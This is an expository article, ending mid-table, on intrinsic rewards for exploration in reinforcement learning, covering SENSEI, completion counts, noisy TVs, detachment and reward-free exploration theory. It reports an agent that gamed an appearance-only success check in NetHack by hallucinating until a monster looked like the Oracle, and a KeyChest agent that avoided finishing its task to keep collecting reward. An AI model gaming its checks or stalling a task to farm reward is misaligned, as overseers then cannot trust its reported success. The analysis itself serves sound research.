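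4. They let a new agent explore for a million steps, with the score of each image as part of its reward.

The third step treats each choice as a matter of probability. For two images $o_1$ and $o_2$, the network's scores imply that GPT-4 prefers the first with probability

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{R(o_1)}}{e^{R(o_1)} + e^{R(o_2)}}$$

Training adjusts $R$ to make GPT-4's choices as probable as possible. If GPT-4 picks an image of an open drawer over one of an idle arm, training raises the drawer image's score and lowers the other's. When two scores are two points apart, the higher-scoring image has about an 88 percent probability of being chosen, and when they are equal, each image has a 50 percent probability. Where GPT-4 has no preference, training pulls the two scores together.

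The agent's world model also learns to predict the score, so during play the agent can estimate how interesting an imagined future would be before it moves, without consulting GPT-4.

### Seeking interest, then uncertainty

An agent with only this score could find one interesting view and stay there. Klissarov and colleagues had met the same difficulty in NetHack. They divided the reward for each message by a power of the number of times it had already appeared in the episode, so that a repeated message soon earned very little. SENSEI has no messages to count, so it uses ensemble disagreement to keep the agent moving on. The weights of the two rewards depend on how interesting the current state is:

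$$r_t = \begin{cases} \alpha^{\text{explore}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}_t \ge Q_k \\[4pt] \alpha^{\text{go}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta^{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{dis}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted interest, $r^{\text{dis}}$ is the disagreement, and $Q_k$ is a running estimate of the $k$-th quantile of interest. In the main RoboDesk runs, $k$ was 0.75, so roughly the top quarter of states counted as interesting. The weights on interest and disagreement were 1 and 0 below $Q_k$, and 0.1 and 1 above it.

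An arm over an empty part of the desk therefore gets reward only from the interest term, which should lead it to something like the drawer. Once it is there, the interest term shrinks to a tenth, and the arm gets the most reward by trying actions for which its models predict different results, such as pulling the handle.

Sancaktar and colleagues also tried six pairs of fixed weights without switching. None did better than the switching rule, and the arm's behaviour depended heavily on the weights. When the weight on interest was high, the arm played mostly with the drawer, the buttons and one of the blocks.

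### A million steps at the desk

The desk in these experiments has three buttons, a drawer, a sliding cabinet, a flat block, an upright block, a ball and a bin. The robot is counted as interacting with a button, the drawer or the cabinet when its joint has shifted by more than a small fixed amount, and with a block or the ball when the object's speed along some axis has passed a threshold. Sancaktar and colleagues ran each method for a million steps with three random seeds.

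Under Plan2Explore, the arm mostly stretched itself out. Under random network distillation, it moved around the middle of the scene and mostly hit the buttons, which are in that area and close to where the arm starts. With the interest reward alone, it kept to the buttons, drawer and flat block, and largely left alone the cabinet, upright block and ball, which are farther from its starting position. It had no incentive to explore further once it had found something interesting nearby. Under the full SENSEI reward, the arm interacted with most of the objects more often, on average, than under the other methods.

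The completion counts looked similar overall. The arm completed most tasks more often under SENSEI than under Plan2Explore or random network distillation.

The comparison with Plan2Explore is the most informative of these about the reward, because SENSEI and Plan2Explore use the same kind of world model and the same learning algorithm. The agent with random network distillation had no world model, and the earlier experiments with CEE-US showed how much the learner can matter. But SENSEI had some advantages over Plan2Explore. The main comparison used the best of four settings for SENSEI, though it did at least as well as Plan2Explore with the other three. SENSEI's million steps also don't include the million steps of earlier play that supplied the images for GPT-4.

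Three seeds are also very few for comparing methods task by task. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second one time in twenty. Sancaktar and colleagues list 17 tasks, so we would expect nearly one such win for SENSEI by chance alone. A lead in a majority of tasks is stronger evidence than one such win, but some of the tasks are closely linked, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

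### Completions that nobody aimed at

The arm's stretching under Plan2Explore completes tasks. When the arm stretches against the sliding cabinet, it pushes the door all the way to one side, which meets the success condition for opening the slide. Elsewhere, Sancaktar and colleagues describe what seems to be the same push as closing the cabinet. When the arm stretches towards the upright block, it can push the block off the table, which is also a listed task. A block or ball that falls off the table sometimes lands in the bin, and that completes another task.

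The bin is barely visible from the agent's camera, so an image-based reward does little to encourage aiming for it. For every method, Sancaktar and colleagues attribute bin-task completions mainly to objects that happened to fall there. The more objects a method knocks off the table, the more end up in the bin, so a single shove can add two completions to the count, one for each task.

From a rough reading of the task list, an arm that only sweeps and stretches could complete eight of the 17 tasks: pressing each of the three buttons, opening the slide, pushing either block off the table, and getting the flat block or the ball into the bin. The other nine tasks, which involve pulling the drawer, lifting something, putting something on the shelf or stacking the blocks, are much harder to do by accident. A lead on these nine would therefore be better evidence of purposeful play than a lead on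 the first eight.

Methods can also rank differently by interactions than by completions in the cabinet task. Every movement of the door counts as an interaction, but the task requires the door to be fully open in one direction. An arm that slides the door back and forth can collect many interactions and few completions, while one that pushes it hard to the end of its track gets a completion from a single movement. Sancaktar and colleagues use this difference to explain why completions of the slide task don't reflect how much each method explored the door's movement. Plan2Explore often completes the task just by stretching the arm. The method with fewer completions may therefore have provided better data for learning how a sliding door moves.

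They say that opening the drawer fully is likewise different from opening and closing it repeatedly. They also added an easier task that requires opening the drawer only slightly. An arm that often tugs at the drawer but rarely opens it fully would score near zero on the original task and well on the easier one.

### The chest that ends the episode

A low completion count can be misleading too. Sancaktar and colleagues also tested SENSEI in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games based on NetHack. In KeyChest, a game they designed, the agent must find a key in one room of a maze and use it to open a chest in another. An episode lasts up to 800 steps and ends as soon as the chest opens.

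With the interest reward alone, the agent often picked up the key and reached the chest, but then stayed near it without opening it. Standing there with the key earned interest reward, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and prevented the agent from earning more.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive is. If the agent earns 0.8 per step beside the chest and has 200 steps left, staying is worth $0.8 \times 200 = 160$. Opening the chest at once would have to bring a single payment of more than 160 to be the better choice. Discounting reduces that figure, but not by enough to matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth

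$$0.8 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 69$$

so a final payment of 1 would still be far too small. In fact, an agent that received 1 for opening the chest and knew how much time was left would do best to hover for 199 steps and open the chest on the last one. Without discounting, this would earn it 160.2.

SENSEI's switching rule weakens the incentive to hover. In KeyChest, the weight of interest falls from 1 to 0.25 above the threshold, so the same 200 steps would earn 40 from interest instead of 160. Disagreement then rewards the agent for trying actions whose results the models cannot yet predict. The agent did open the chest much more often under the full reward. By this reasoning, though, the incentive to hover should grow again once the models can predict what happens when the chest opens.

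In KeyChest, the hovering agent gets a low completion count because of a bad incentive, even though it can do everything the task requires except the last action. The count doesn't distinguish an agent that reaches the chest with the key and never opens it from one that never finds the key. In the second game, KeyRoom, the agent has to fetch a key in a large room and unlock a door to a smaller room with an exit. With interest alone, it often picked up the key but then didn't explore enough to find the door, so the low count there reflects missing knowledge of the room.

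When completing the task ends the episode, the number of completions also depends on speed. The agents in MiniHack explored for 500,000 steps, which is 625 full-length episodes of KeyChest. An agent that opened the chest on the last step of every episode would complete the task 625 times. One that always opened it after 200 steps would complete it 2,500 times, even though both succeed in every episode.

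### Where the sense of interest comes from

The network $R$ learns what is interesting only from the pairs of images that GPT-4 compared. If the first agent never lifted the ball, none of those pairs shows a lifted ball, so $R$ extrapolates the score of such an image from other images.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested how much the first dataset matters by replacing GPT-4 with a hand-written rule, which they call an oracle, and applying it to two sets of images, one from Plan2Explore and one from CEE-US. CEE-US had the exact positions of all the objects and so had produced more complex play. With the Plan2Explore images, the new agent concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, the same two objects that the stretching arm had been hitting. With the CEE-US images, it played more with the ball, the flat block and the drawer. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difference probably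 comes from the habits of the agent that collected the images. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the process, with GPT-4 judging images from a SENSEI run, so that each round starts from richer play.

The camera's position also affected the play. RoboDesk's usual view from above often hid objects behind the arm, so Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera to the right-hand side, which made the buttons' lights harder to see. They also showed GPT-4 each pair from a second camera on the left and discarded the pair if the two answers differed, which left about 70 percent of the pairs. With both cameras, the arm interacted more with the drawer, which is easier to see from the left. With the right camera alone, it interacted more with the ball and the blocks, which usually start on the right. The version with only the right camera also trained on all 200,000 pairs, so the view may not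 account for the whole difference.

In the comparison of annotators, the oracle led to more interactions than GPT-4. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gives a much noisier signal and that better vision-language models would improve the method. This seems plausible, but the oracle also had an easier test. It labels a state as interesting if an object is moving, the drawer is open, the gripper is almost touching a block or a handle, or the blocks are stacked. The experimenters measured success by how often objects moved. An agent trained on the oracle's labels therefore learns to do nearly the same thing they counted, so we would expect it to score higher.

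GPT-4's prompt has some of the same content. Its examples of what is interesting are holding an object, pushing a button, opening the drawer and a stack of objects, and its example of what is uninteresting is an arm that stretches without touching anything. Most of these examples are close to tasks on the list, and the uninteresting example describes what Plan2Explore mostly does. Sancaktar and colleagues also used the oracle to choose which pairs to give GPT-4, so that interesting moments would appear alongside dull ones. They think a larger random sample would make this step unnecessary.

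In a version without the hints, GPT-4 first described an image of the desk and listed what would be interesting to do there. It then compared the pairs guided only by its own description. The arm interacted with the objects about as often as before, so the method doesn't depend on hints from an expert. But GPT-4 had recognised what kind of desk this was and what people do at such desks. It wrote that the scene appears to be "designed for testing robotic manipulation", and its list includes grasping objects, pressing buttons and stacking.

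In Klissarov and colleagues' best-known result, an agent trained only on their intrinsic reward scored higher in NetHack than one trained on the score itself. This intrinsic reward also drew on information about the task. Llama 2 compared messages from games played by an agent trained to maximise the score, and the standard prompt mentioned score, gold, killing monsters and going deeper into the dungeon. The agent still performed well when the prompt contained no information about the game, though less well than with it.

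This limits what the completion counts can show, though it isn't a flaw in the methods, whose purpose is to give the agent a human sense of what is worth doing. When the reward comes from a description of opening drawers and the arm then opens drawers, the count shows that the description influenced the arm's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that an intrinsic reward without such a description would lead to completed tasks.

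### When a count becomes evidence

None of these studies proposes a standard for completion counts, but the cases above suggest what one should include.

The first requirement is a comparison with random actions. *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (2023) calls what such counts measure "coincidental success", meaning that the robot reaches the arrangement in a goal image it has never had access to. In those experiments, the robot did this three to ten times as often as with random exploration, depending on the task. The RoboDesk comparison doesn't include an arm that moves at random, so it is hard to say how many of the blocks random movement would have knocked off the desk.

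The baseline also depends on the kind of randomness. If an arm receives a new random command at every step, the commands largely cancel out and it trembles near its starting position. If it holds each command for a second or so, it makes long sweeps and probably knocks over a lot. The second arm is the better baseline because it moves more like Plan2Explore's arm. Any ratio should also be reported with the raw success rates, since ten times a success rate of one in a thousand is only one in a hundred.

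A total over all tasks hides which tasks were completed. If one arm only opened the slide, 900 times, and another opened the slide 200 times, opened the drawer 100 times and lifted the ball 50 times, the first arm would have the higher total, 900 to 350. Sancaktar and colleagues avoid this by reporting each task separately. Readers still need to treat linked tasks, such as pushing a block off the table and getting it into the bin, as roughly one piece of evidence. They also need to know whether a completed task counts once or at every step, because a drawer that opens at step 50 of a 250-step RoboDesk episode and stays open could add either 1 or about 200 to the count.

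Repeatability is the hardest of these to establish. In a simulator, an experimenter can save the state a few seconds before a completion, restart the agent from there twenty times, and see how often the completion recurs. A block that bounced into the bin by luck will rarely do so again. But the stretching arm would pass this test, because it would push the door open nearly every time. The experimenter has to move the object to find out whether the arm's behaviour depends on it. If the upright block starts 20 centimetres to the left, an arm that responds to the block will go left too, while an arm that merely stretches will miss it.

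A completion may not be what people meant by the task, even if the agent can repeat it and it depends on the right objects. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on their intrinsic reward together with a task reward for finding the Oracle, a character deep in NetHack's dungeon. The agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then wait beside another monster until that monster looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the game's test checked only appearances. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle. The agent was also training on the task reward, so this was not free play. But completion counts from free play depend on the same kind of automatic test, so somebody has to watch at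 least a sample of the completions.

Researchers can also test how useful the play data is instead of counting completed tasks. Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) also use vision-language models to guide exploration. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, they measure how diverse the exploration is and how well policies trained on the data perform. Sancaktar and colleagues' project page, *sensei paper*, reports tests on three RoboDesk tasks after play: opening the drawer, lifting the ball, and pushing the upright block off the table.

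An accidental completion can still help in such tests if the agent keeps its recorded data and its world model. The first few accidents may then help a lot and the next thousand of the same kind very little, although each adds one to the completion count.

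## Why do intrinsic rewards and task rewards come apart?

A task reward for opening the drawer is the same on the thousandth success as on the first. An intrinsic reward changes with the agent's history, because it depends on what the agent has already seen, how well its models predict, and how its networks encode an image. The two rewards can diverge for several unrelated reasons. The agent may find something that never becomes predictable. It may stop earning reward for a useful behaviour because it has already learned that behaviour, or fail to return to a place where there was more to find. Its encoding may also give little weight to the objects people care about.

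### Noise that more data does not remove

When the reward is prediction error, randomness earns reward for as long as the agent stays near it. If a model $f$ predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state and action, its expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s' - f(s,a)\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[s'] - f(s,a)\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(s')$$

Learning shrinks the first part, the distance between the prediction and the true average, but not the second. Suppose a lamp on the desk is on (1) or off (0) at random, with equal chances. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. If the error for the drawer has fallen to 0.01, watching the lamp earns 25 times as much intrinsic reward as pulling the drawer.

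Researchers call such a source a noisy TV, after a thought experiment that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran as an actual experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They built a simulated maze of nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. An agent that received only the task reward, 1 for reaching the goal, never found it. With a prediction-error reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still came to reach the goal consistently. These agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the TV, which agents in free play would lack.

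Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model, or a camera that misses part of the scene can produce the same lasting error as a truly random TV. The tumbling blocks that CEE-US kept returning to are an example.

Some intrinsic rewards avoid certain kinds of noisy TV but not others. The inverse-dynamics features of Pathak and colleagues keep only what helps to identify the agent's action, so they should leave out a TV that runs by itself. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture reveals which action it took, so the features may keep the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness. Random network distillation rewards unfamiliar views, so a TV that flips among a few preset pictures soon yields little reward. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a TV with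 an endless supply of new pictures could keep such an agent watching forever.

Ensemble disagreement should deal with both. If several models each estimate the average of a random outcome from $n$ independent samples, and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, their disagreement is about $\sigma^2/n$. For the lamp that is 0.025 after ten samples and 0.00025 after a thousand, so the reward fades. It takes longer to fade when the source is noisier, and early in play the noise can easily produce more reward than the drawer. The calculation also assumes that the agent meets the same situation repeatedly. If each random picture is the input for the next prediction, the models never get the same input twice and may keep disagreeing.

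Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much this matters in MountainCar, a small control problem whose state is a car's position and velocity. They divided the states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In one version, they added an extra action that, when set above zero, froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. With this action available, average coverage over five runs fell from 91 to 61 percent under ensemble disagreement and from 91 to 13 percent under prediction error with inverse-dynamics features.

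The absolute drops are hard to interpret because the car can't move while the noise is on. An agent that set the extra action at random would lose about half its steps without being drawn to the noise. Comparing the methods is more useful, and disagreement did fairly well in that comparison. Only the method Hou and colleagues propose covered more under noise, at 67 percent, and its runs varied so much that five are too few to establish a difference.

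That method rewards learning progress, an idea that goes back to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. A second network estimates how large the model's error was before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the error now. A random source brings no improvement and so no lasting reward. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead subtract an estimate of how large the error will be once the model has learned all it can:

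$$r_t = e(s_t,a_t \mid \theta_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $e$ is the current model's prediction error and $\phi$ is a critic network trained to estimate how much of that error will remain after learning. For the lamp, the two terms converge and cancel. The critic can learn this early because estimating how hard an event is to predict is easier than predicting it. The remaining error also includes whatever this model can't learn, so a tumbling block should eventually stop producing reward too. In a grid world with learnable and random regions, the method trained a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation did. Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of the comparison because they wanted rewards that need only one world model.

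Even a perfect remedy for noise would not fully close the gap. It would direct the agent to whatever it can learn, including how its arm moves through empty air, even when learning this doesn't help with the task.

### Behaviour that stops paying

Rewards for surprise and uncertainty have to fade, or the agent would never move on from its first discovery. In Singh and colleagues' playroom, this fading was an advantage because the agent stored its routine for the light switch before moving on. Many later agents have a single policy and don't store separate routines, so when the reward for a behaviour fades, further training changes the policy and the behaviour disappears.

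Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) observed this in two simulated robots in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*. One was a JACO arm with a three-fingered gripper and two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. The other was OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes with prediction error as its only reward. The arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds each, so its training took about 23 days of robot time.

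The arm first pushed both cubes around, and soon learned to push them up the slopes, which made them easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it interacted more with the red cube and, for the first time, spent a long period lifting it. By 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the slopes. From around 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace and over long distances, but held them lower. At about 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once.

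Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and tested each copy at reaching and lifting. Lifting was strongest between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes. Someone who tested only the final policy would have badly underestimated what the arm had been able to do earlier, although its behavior by then was arguably more sophisticated.

The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance, then stumbled back and forth. At around episode 40,000 it stood on one leg with its arms out, and it later learned to sit down. It returned to walking at about 55,000 and to balancing at about 70,000, with variations such as bending its knees. A behaviour can therefore come back after it fades, but this isn't guaranteed. The simulation ended an episode early if the robot tilted more than 15 degrees, which cut off all further reward. That rule gave the robot a strong incentive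 to stay upright, much as the chest in KeyChest gave an agent an incentive not to finish, but staying upright happened to be something people wanted.

Each timeline comes from a single run, and both robots received exact joint and object positions instead of camera images, so the order and timing may differ in other runs or for robots that use camera images.

Groth and colleagues propose to remedy this by saving behaviours as they appear. They trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it explore using five saved policies, chosen at random from one stretch of play. Policies from episodes 10,000 to 20,000, or from 20,000 to 30,000, sped up learning about as much as a set of practice rewards designed by hand for the purpose. This is encouraging, but both stretches come from the period when the arm was learning to lift. They didn't test policies from after episode 30,000, and for a different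 task, someone would have to find out which part of the play was useful. They regard the choice of which behaviours to keep as an open problem.

Fading does less harm when the agent carries over its recordings instead of its policy, as long as recordings of the faded behaviour are still in memory. In this experiment, the memory had a fixed size, and new recordings replaced old ones at random.

### Frontiers the agent cannot get back to

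Sometimes the agent could still earn plenty of intrinsic reward somewhere but can't get back there. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways this can happen, called detachment and derailment.

They illustrate detachment with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes and earns intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar places. The agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze, finds reward there too, and explores all of it. By then it has forgotten the route through the west maze. The unexplored half still offers reward, but the agent has used up the reward along the way, so nothing leads it back there. They call intrinsic reward "nearly always a consumable resource". Letting the reward slowly grow back would not solve this, since the agent could lose its way back to the unexplored area again in the same way.

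Derailment occurs when an agent knows how to reach a place but random variation in its actions keeps it from getting there. Most learning algorithms add this variation so that the agent discovers new things. If reaching a place takes 50 exact actions and the agent has a 5 percent chance of taking a wrong one at each step, it arrives in only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent, of attempts. With 100 actions, it arrives in about 0.6 percent. Reducing the randomness makes the agent more likely to arrive, but leaves it with little variation for exploring once it gets there.

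*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of this from a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on the correct one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Agents trained for a billion frames with an intrinsic reward for reaching rarely visited states never put the object on the correct shelf. In all 20 runs, the arm touched the object and at some point had a finger on each side of it. But in 18 runs it reached that grasp at most a tenth as often as it touched the object. In one of the other two it never lifted the object, and in the other it lifted the object far less often than it grasped it.

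States with a grasp were often among the least visited, so they carried some of the highest intrinsic rewards. The reward favored these useful states, but the policy couldn't reliably reach them. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this mainly to derailment. The visit counts fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a grasp takes more precision than a touch and would be rarer under almost any method.

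Their own algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to one of them without random variation, and only then explores. It found ways to put the object on all four shelves in about a fiftieth of the frames. In this experiment it returned by restoring a saved simulator state, which no physical robot can do. A version that returns using a learned policy works on video games, but the arm experiment did not use it.

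Detachment and derailment are failures to collect the reward, so a better reward function would not necessarily help with either. They resemble the earlier result in which a planner led the arm to handle blocks far more than a trained policy did under the same novelty reward.

### The same event in different features

Most intrinsic rewards measure a distance, such as the distance between a predicted and an actual state, which depends on how the agent represents the state. Suppose a model mispredicts a drawer's position by 10 centimetres and the elbow's angle by 0.3 radians. If the drawer's position is measured in metres, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, so the elbow contributes nine times as much reward as the drawer. If it is measured in centimetres, the same errors give squared values of 100 and 0.09, so the drawer contributes over a thousand times as much as the elbow.

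Rescaling every quantity to a common range removes the problem of units, but it treats all the quantities as equally important. With camera images, an object's weight in the reward depends on how many pixels it covers. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a block might cover 20 pixels and the arm 600. If the model is equally wrong about each pixel, its error about the arm produces 30 times as much intrinsic reward as its error about the block.

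This is one reason to compute the reward from learned features instead of pixels. Burda and colleagues compared prediction error computed on four representations: raw pixels, the output of a network with fixed random weights, the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), and inverse-dynamics features. They again evaluated the agents by their hidden Atari scores. Pixels did badly everywhere. Across 48 games, agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 percent, and agents with random features in 70 percent. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55 percent of the games, so neither was clearly better.

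The ranking also depended on which level the agents played after training. In Super Mario Bros., agents trained on the first level and then continued on others. Both kinds of features helped on a level that looked similar, but only the inverse-dynamics features helped on a level with night-time colours.

High game scores may also make curiosity look better matched to tasks than it is. In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves patterns the agent hasn't seen, and losing the game brings back the familiar wall, so seeking novelty also raises the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players from one new thing to the next. A robot's desk isn't designed to make unfamiliar views useful. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

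Inverse-dynamics features are particularly weak for robot arms because they need only enough information to infer the agent's motor command, and the change in the arm's posture usually reveals it. A network trained this way could ignore the drawer completely and still infer the command. Opening the drawer would then earn no more intrinsic reward than the arm's movement alone, however badly the model predicted the drawer.

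### Exploring enough for every task

None of these causes makes a gap inevitable in every environment. An agent that visited every part of its environment often enough would be ready for any task, whatever its intrinsic reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this and calculates how much exploration it takes.

They assume an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, both finite. The agent observes the state exactly, and each episode lasts $H$ steps and begins afresh from the same distribution of starting states. After free play, the agent receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as awkward as possible, and must find a policy using only the data it has. They count the policy as good enough if its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller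 terms, the number of exploration episodes that suffices is

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

After that many episodes, with high probability, the same data serves any number of reward functions.

For each state and time step, the algorithm creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 for everything else, and learns policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from the whole set, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and plans with those estimates once it receives the real reward. The algorithm can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they can't add much to any policy's return.

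Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. In some environments, an agent that explores without knowing the reward needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, while one that knows the reward from the start needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. Preparing for every possible task can therefore take up to $S$ times as many episodes as preparing for one. This is because an agent that knows the reward only has to learn the average value of what follows an action, while one that doesn't must learn the probabilities of all the possible next states.

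A robot needs much less exploration to prepare for a limited list of tasks than for every possible task, even if the list is long. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for $N$ possible reward functions that needs exploration proportional to the number of states $S$ instead of $S^2$, and this amount grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

The theorem is also relevant to intrinsic rewards already in use, such as state entropy. Jin and colleagues note that a policy that maximizes state entropy would cover the states in a similar way to their own. They calculate that the existing algorithm for finding such a policy would need a number of episodes that grows as $S^5$, but given enough time it would also prepare the agent for every task.

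This guarantee covers only later performance. While exploring, such an agent spends most of its time in states that no one will ever set a task about. On the desk, it would visit every posture it could reach in empty air, both with the drawer open and with it closed. An observer who counted completed tasks or time in contact with objects might think the play was poor.

### Skills and the worst case

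Some agents carry over a library of skills to the next task instead of data. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked whether such a library always contains the best policy for that task, whatever it is. They studied methods that reward distinguishable skills, such as the one in *Diversity is All You Need*.

Their analysis describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. If a reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by those shares. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and for every reward at least one best policy lies at a corner. The discovered skills also lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward.

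There can be far more corners than skills, though. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, but skill discovery finds at most $|S|$ distinct skills, except in special cases where several corners are equally far from the average. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions could have up to about a million corners but would yield at most 10 skills. Asking for more skills doesn't help, because the extra ones duplicate those already found. In one example with three states, the method found only two skills.

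As a starting point for further learning, the skills do better. Let $\rho$ be the average distribution of states across the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this average solves the following problem:

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Bigl[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\Vert\, \rho)\Bigr]$$

The formula can be read as a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent picks a starting distribution $\rho$, and the opponent picks the reward $r$ that is worst for the agent. The agent then adapts to a new distribution $\rho^*$. Its loss is the return it still misses compared with the best policy $\rho^+$, plus how far it had to move from $\rho$, which the last term measures. If $\rho$ gave the wanted state a probability of one half, moving all the way there would add $\log 2$, about 0.7, to the loss. If $\rho$ gave that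 state a probability of one percent, the move would add about 4.6. The best starting distribution is one that is not too far from any possible policy.

The worst case covers many tasks that nobody would set, such as holding the elbow at one odd angle. A starting point that prepares for all of these may be worse for tasks with drawers and blocks than one that ignores them. The proof also assumes that the agent can change its distribution of states directly, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an idealised model of adaptation. A real learner has to adjust network weights and find out by trial how this changes the states it visits.

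### A small desk seen through a camera

A simple example shows why these theorems don't settle the question for an arm with a camera. Suppose the arm has two joints with ten possible angles each, and a desk drawer is either open or closed, which makes 200 states. If the robot observes the state exactly, Jin and colleagues' result applies, and enough exploration will cover every posture the arm can take with the drawer open.

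If the robot has a camera and the light in the room varies among 1,000 levels of brightness, counting every distinct image as a state gives 200,000 states. The bound grows with $S^2$, so it becomes a million times larger, even though the lighting has no bearing on any task. A real camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice, so the bound has no practical meaning there. The limit on the number of skills has no practical meaning either, because a limit of one skill per possible image rules out nothing.

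The robot therefore needs an encoder that treats similar images as the same state. Suppose it learns one that keeps the two joint angles and ignores the drawer. The robot then distinguishes only 100 states, and it can visit all of them many times, and so count the desk as fully explored, without ever opening the drawer. Its skills will be at most 100 postures, which will be a good starting point for tasks about postures. A reward for an open drawer can't be defined in terms of these states.

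The arm can also block the camera's view of the drawer. The robot then can't tell whether the drawer is open or closed, although both theorems assume that it knows which state it is in.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase scheme by replacing the table of states with features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a sample complexity of order $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ for this approach, which depends on the number of features $d$ but not on the number of states. For the small desk, this would remove the problem with the lighting. But the result requires features in which the environment behaves linearly, and someone has to supply them in advance. An arm with a camera usually has to learn its features from the images that its own play produces. If the drawer stays shut during play, nothing in those images trains the encoder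 to represent an open one.

The robot's time is also limited, so it can't visit everything. Whatever reward governs what it visits will prepare it better for some tasks than for others.

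## Does more intrinsic reward go with more task success?

Researchers can test this by scoring recordings of trained agents for both intrinsic reward and task success, then checking whether the two scores rise together. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) did this for video games in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* and found moderate positive correlations, though these depend heavily on one agent that never did anything. A study of children and adults in another game also found positive correlations for some intrinsic rewards. But even a strong correlation among existing recordings can reverse once an agent is trained to maximize the intrinsic reward.

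### Two billion steps, scored afterwards

Matusch and colleagues used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task in which the player collects wood. They ran seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained only on the task reward. The other four came from two curiosity methods, random network distillation and the inverse-dynamics method of Pathak and colleagues, each trained once on intrinsic reward alone and once with the task reward added. Every agent played each Atari game for 100 million frames. Minecraft runs more slowly, so they left out the two inverse-dynamics agents and ran the other five for 12 million frames each. This gave 26 pairs of agent and game, and about 2.1 billion time steps.

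None of the scores came from the rewards the agents had received while training. Matusch and colleagues shrank every stored image to 8 by 8 grey cells with four levels of brightness, and gave each distinct picture a number. For each agent they counted how often action $a$ led from picture $x$ to picture $x'$, and calculated three quantities from the counts:

- Input entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$, is high when the agent saw many pictures about equally often.
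- Information gain measures how much the agent could have learned about which picture follows which. They started from a belief that allowed every successor and measured how far the recorded transitions narrowed it.
- Empowerment, $H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, x')$, measures how much the next picture reveals about the action. This is the influence the agent actually used, whereas the definition given earlier takes the most it could have used.

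They also measured how closely each agent's play resembled human play, as the number of pictures that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If an agent saw 1,000 distinct pictures, the humans saw 500, and 100 were common to both, the similarity would be 100/1,400, or about 7 percent. The correlations over all 26 pairs were:

| | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
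|---|---|---|---|
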